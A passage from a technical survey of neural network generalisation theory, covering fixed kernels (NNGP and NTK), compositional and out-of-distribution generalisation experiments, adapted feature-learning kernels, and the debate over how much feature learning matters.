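In the hardest version of the task, the training set leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Always answering category 1 in context 1 and category 2 in context 2 is correct for two-thirds of the remaining inputs and wrong for all the omitted ones.

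Fixed kernels for infinitely wide random networks were either 100% or 0% accurate on these omitted inputs, depending on depth and nonlinearity. They succeeded when they responded strongly to pairs of components, such as a context and a feature, relative to single components. Feature-learning ReLU networks failed because they relied on the context cue. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision Transformers trained on image versions of the task also did worse than chance.

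A fixed-kernel calculation with a favourable architecture would therefore predict perfect accuracy where these trained networks failed. When training omitted fewer combinations, the shortcut was less useful, and both the trained networks and most of the kernels generalised correctly.

### Adding familiar numbers in new combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld also derive what a fixed kernel can do with new combinations in general. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. This remains true in the kernel of an infinitely wide random network. If each input has two components, the prediction for an unseen pair must then be a sum of one value for each component:

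f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

On training pairs, an additional term for the particular combination lets the kernel fit any labels. This term does not carry over to new pairs.

Adding two numbers should suit such a kernel. Suppose each component stands for a hidden value between −4 and 4, the target is the sum of the two values, and every training pair contains at least one 0. For the NNGP of one hidden ReLU layer, the kernel value is 1 for identical pairs, 0.609 for pairs that share one component and 0.318 for pairs that share none. Let S be the share of the similarity due to single components,

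S = (0.609 − 0.318)/(1 − 0.318) = 0.426.

With p reference values that appear in combination with everything else, the prediction for an unseen pair is the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

The only reference value here is 0, so p = 1 and m = 0.74. The kernel predicts 5.9 for 4 + 4. With two hidden layers, m falls to 0.60 and the prediction falls to 4.8. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this effect a memorisation leak, because the kernel stores part of each training answer in the term for that combination.

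This prediction was tested with photographs and images of digits in place of the hidden values. The trained networks' outputs for new pairs were also roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small. As the theory predicts, the outputs improved with more reference values, and convolutional networks with more fully connected layers did worse.

In the convolutional networks, S changed substantially during training, so the formula, which uses the initial kernel, predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. In simpler fully connected ReLU networks, feature learning sometimes eliminated the error. With reference values of −4 and 4, these networks predicted every new sum correctly, whereas the one-layer NNGP would predict only 85% of each sum's true value.

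### A relation that a fixed kernel cannot learn

In another task, the network must decide whether two items belong to the same class. If it has learned that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. No fixed kernel of the kind described above can do this.

To see why, take items A and B from one class and D and E from another, and suppose the pairs (A, B), (D, E), (A, E) and (D, B) are all missing from training. Because predictions for unseen pairs are sums,

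f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B).

The correct labels are 1 for each matching pair on the left and −1 for each non-matching pair on the right, so the left side should equal 2 and the right side −2. The kernel's lowest possible squared loss on these four pairs is 1, which it reaches by predicting 0 for all of them. More training examples do not help unless they include some of these four pairs.

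Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on this task. Networks with large initial weights stayed in the kernel regime and failed as predicted, while those with very small initial weights learned features and generalised correctly. Individual hidden units developed identical weights for items in the same class, so what they learned from one pair carried over to others. Convolutional networks on an image version also generalised to some extent, but only if the two digits were not on top of each other.

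### Logical functions with missing inputs

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs with d coordinates, each 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a polynomial, and its degree is the largest number of coordinates multiplied together in one term. If some inputs never appear in training, many polynomials fit the training data perfectly.

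Their theory covers the random-feature models described earlier, trained without a ridge penalty, whose predictions approach the NNGP posterior mean as the width grows. In random features, the squared strength of a term with k factors falls like 1/dᵏ, so fitting a higher-degree term requires larger output weights. For large d, the trained model therefore fits the training data perfectly with as little weight as possible on high-degree terms.

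This gives a definite prediction for the OOD loss. The table shows three cases, with the loss averaged over the unseen inputs.

| Target | Inputs missing from training | Predicted function | Predicted OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = −1 | x₂ | 4 |
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 16 |
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 19.25 |

In the second row, the prediction is −3 when both coordinates are −1, but the correct value is 1. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of only 1. In the last row, the prediction on unseen inputs is the negative of the correct value.

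With 15 coordinates, Transformers in which every position can attend to every other learned functions very close to the predicted ones on tasks including those in the last two rows. The theory, though, was derived for a different architecture with fixed features. Networks with four fully connected hidden layers, and two-layer networks under mean-field scaling, learned a mixture of the predicted function and the true one. If the true function makes up a fraction q of the mixture, the predicted loss is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − q)².

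Changes to the Transformer could also make the prediction fail. Abbe and colleagues removed the position information and let each position attend only to earlier ones. They then trained on a product of two coordinates with one held at 1, as in the first row, for eight combinations of position and fixed coordinate. The true function's share was about half in two cases and at most 0.15 in the other six. A share of 0.55 reduces the OOD loss from the predicted 4 to 0.81.

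The theory has limits. The preference for low degrees is weaker for ReLU than for nonlinearities that express every degree, and it can disappear when d is barely larger than the number of coordinates that matter. Large learning rates can also increase the true function's share in fully connected networks.

### Replacing the fixed kernel with an adapted one

If a network's kernel changes during training, one solution is to calculate the new kernel, as Lauditi and colleagues do for infinitely wide feature-learning networks. When these networks are trained with noisy gradient descent and weight decay, their prediction still has the form of the NNGP posterior mean, but the kernel depends on the labels.

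The adapted kernel balances two penalties. The first is how improbable the kernel is for a network with random weights. The second is how poorly the kernel fits the labels, multiplied by γ₀², where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. In this scaling, both penalties grow in proportion to the width, so their balance doesn't change as the network widens. In the NNGP, only the first grows with width, so the labels lose their influence on the kernel.

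For a linear network with one hidden layer, the balance has a simple solution. If the training inputs are orthogonal, the labels have total squared length 1 and there is no noise, the kernel's strength c along the labels satisfies

c² = c + γ₀².

When γ₀ = 0, c keeps its NNGP value of 1. It rises to 1.62 at γ₀ = 1 and 4.53 at γ₀ = 4. The width does not appear in the equation.

In tests like the CIFAR-10 one described earlier, the adaptive kernels' test loss also tracked that of the trained networks and was usually lower than the fixed kernels' loss. But for a range of small training sets, feature learning led to overfitting and the fixed kernels did better.

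A second version uses an adapted NTK to cover gradient descent with weight decay but no noise. It requires weight decay because otherwise the effects of the initial weights would never fade, and the final kernel alone would not determine the prediction.

Both methods require much more computation than the NNGP. For the noisy version, the unknowns include two matrices per layer, each with a row and a column for every training example. A five-layer network with 1,000 examples has ten of these matrices, with a million entries each. The solver also has to estimate some of the required averages by random sampling. The noise-free version requires simulating a population of hidden units over the whole course of training.

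In the five-layer experiment, the solver started from trained networks' kernels with random noise added. It returned to those kernels, which shows that they are a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solver could have found them without a trained network to start from. Lauditi and colleagues leave faster solvers to future work.

Once we know the adapted kernel, we can evaluate it at shifted test inputs just like the NNGP kernel, but its accuracy there is untested. We also have to recalculate the adapted kernel for each training set, so the learning-curve formula for fixed kernels no longer applies directly.

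### Estimating only the amount of data

A less ambitious approach is to predict how the amount of data a network needs grows with its width and the number of input dimensions. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) does this with calculations short enough to do by hand.

The alignment A measures learning. It is the average of f(x)g(x) divided by the average of g(x)², where f is the network and g is the target. A low loss requires A to be close to 1, because the squared loss is at least (1 − A)² times the average of g(x)². These averages can be taken over a shifted test distribution.

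Now consider the probability that an untrained random network already has an alignment close to 1. Training has to make up for this probability being very small. If it is e^(−E), the number of examples must be at least about

P = 2λE/k,

where λ is the ridge and k is the average squared difference between untrained networks and the target on the training inputs. For instance, with λ = k/2 and E = 1,000, at least about 1,000 examples are necessary.

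The exact probability is usually too hard to calculate, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few simple patterns for each layer. The layer can keep its NNGP kernel, strengthen one feature across all its units, or have a few units specialise in that feature. The pattern that makes alignment most probable gives an estimate of E and a prediction of how the network learns.

The method reproduces several known scaling laws, and the paper tests it on two- and three-layer fully connected networks, convolutional networks and attention heads. The method does not predict a numerical OOD loss, and good alignment doesn't guarantee a low loss. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, a network that computes x₁ + 10x₂ has perfect alignment with the target x₁ but a squared loss of 100. The bound also becomes uninformative as the ridge goes to zero.

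### How much does feature learning matter?

Researchers disagree about how much of deep learning's success depends on feature learning. Some argue that the prior over functions explains most of that success. Random weights produce simple functions much more often than complex ones, so almost any method that fits the training data tends to find a simple one. Chris Mingard and colleagues defended this view in 2020 by comparing how often SGD found particular functions with the Bayesian posterior probabilities of those functions. They found a strong correlation.

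Some of the results above support a version of this view. The Transformers tested by Abbe and colleagues learned nearly the same functions as a model with fixed random features. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their vision networks mostly added up values for familiar components, as a fixed kernel would, although the convolutional networks' kernels had changed considerably. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, the NNGP predicted the loss of ensembles of fully connected networks to within 3%.

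Critics argue that kernel limits leave out what makes deep learning useful. Yang and Hu point out that in the NTK limit, a pretrained network's features are essentially the same as those of a randomly initialised network, so pretraining gives no advantage when a new output layer is trained on a different task. They call this a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of practical networks, and the same argument applies to the NNGP. In their experiments on learning word vectors from text and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples, an infinite-width limit that allows feature learning outperformed both the kernel limits and finite networks. The finite networks approached its performance as they became wider.

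Part of the disagreement comes from equating a finite network's prior over functions with the NNGP. The finite network's prior includes rare weight settings that produce useful internal features. Rubin and colleagues argue that a random network that happens to match a difficult target is likely to have such features, so conditioning on the labels can select them. Evidence that a finite network's prior explains generalisation is therefore not evidence that the NNGP does.

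In the matching task, only the networks with small initial weights learned to match unseen pairs. But without a ridge, the NNGP predicts the same average answers for large and small initial weights, because smaller initial weights only rescale the NNGP kernel of a ReLU network without biases.
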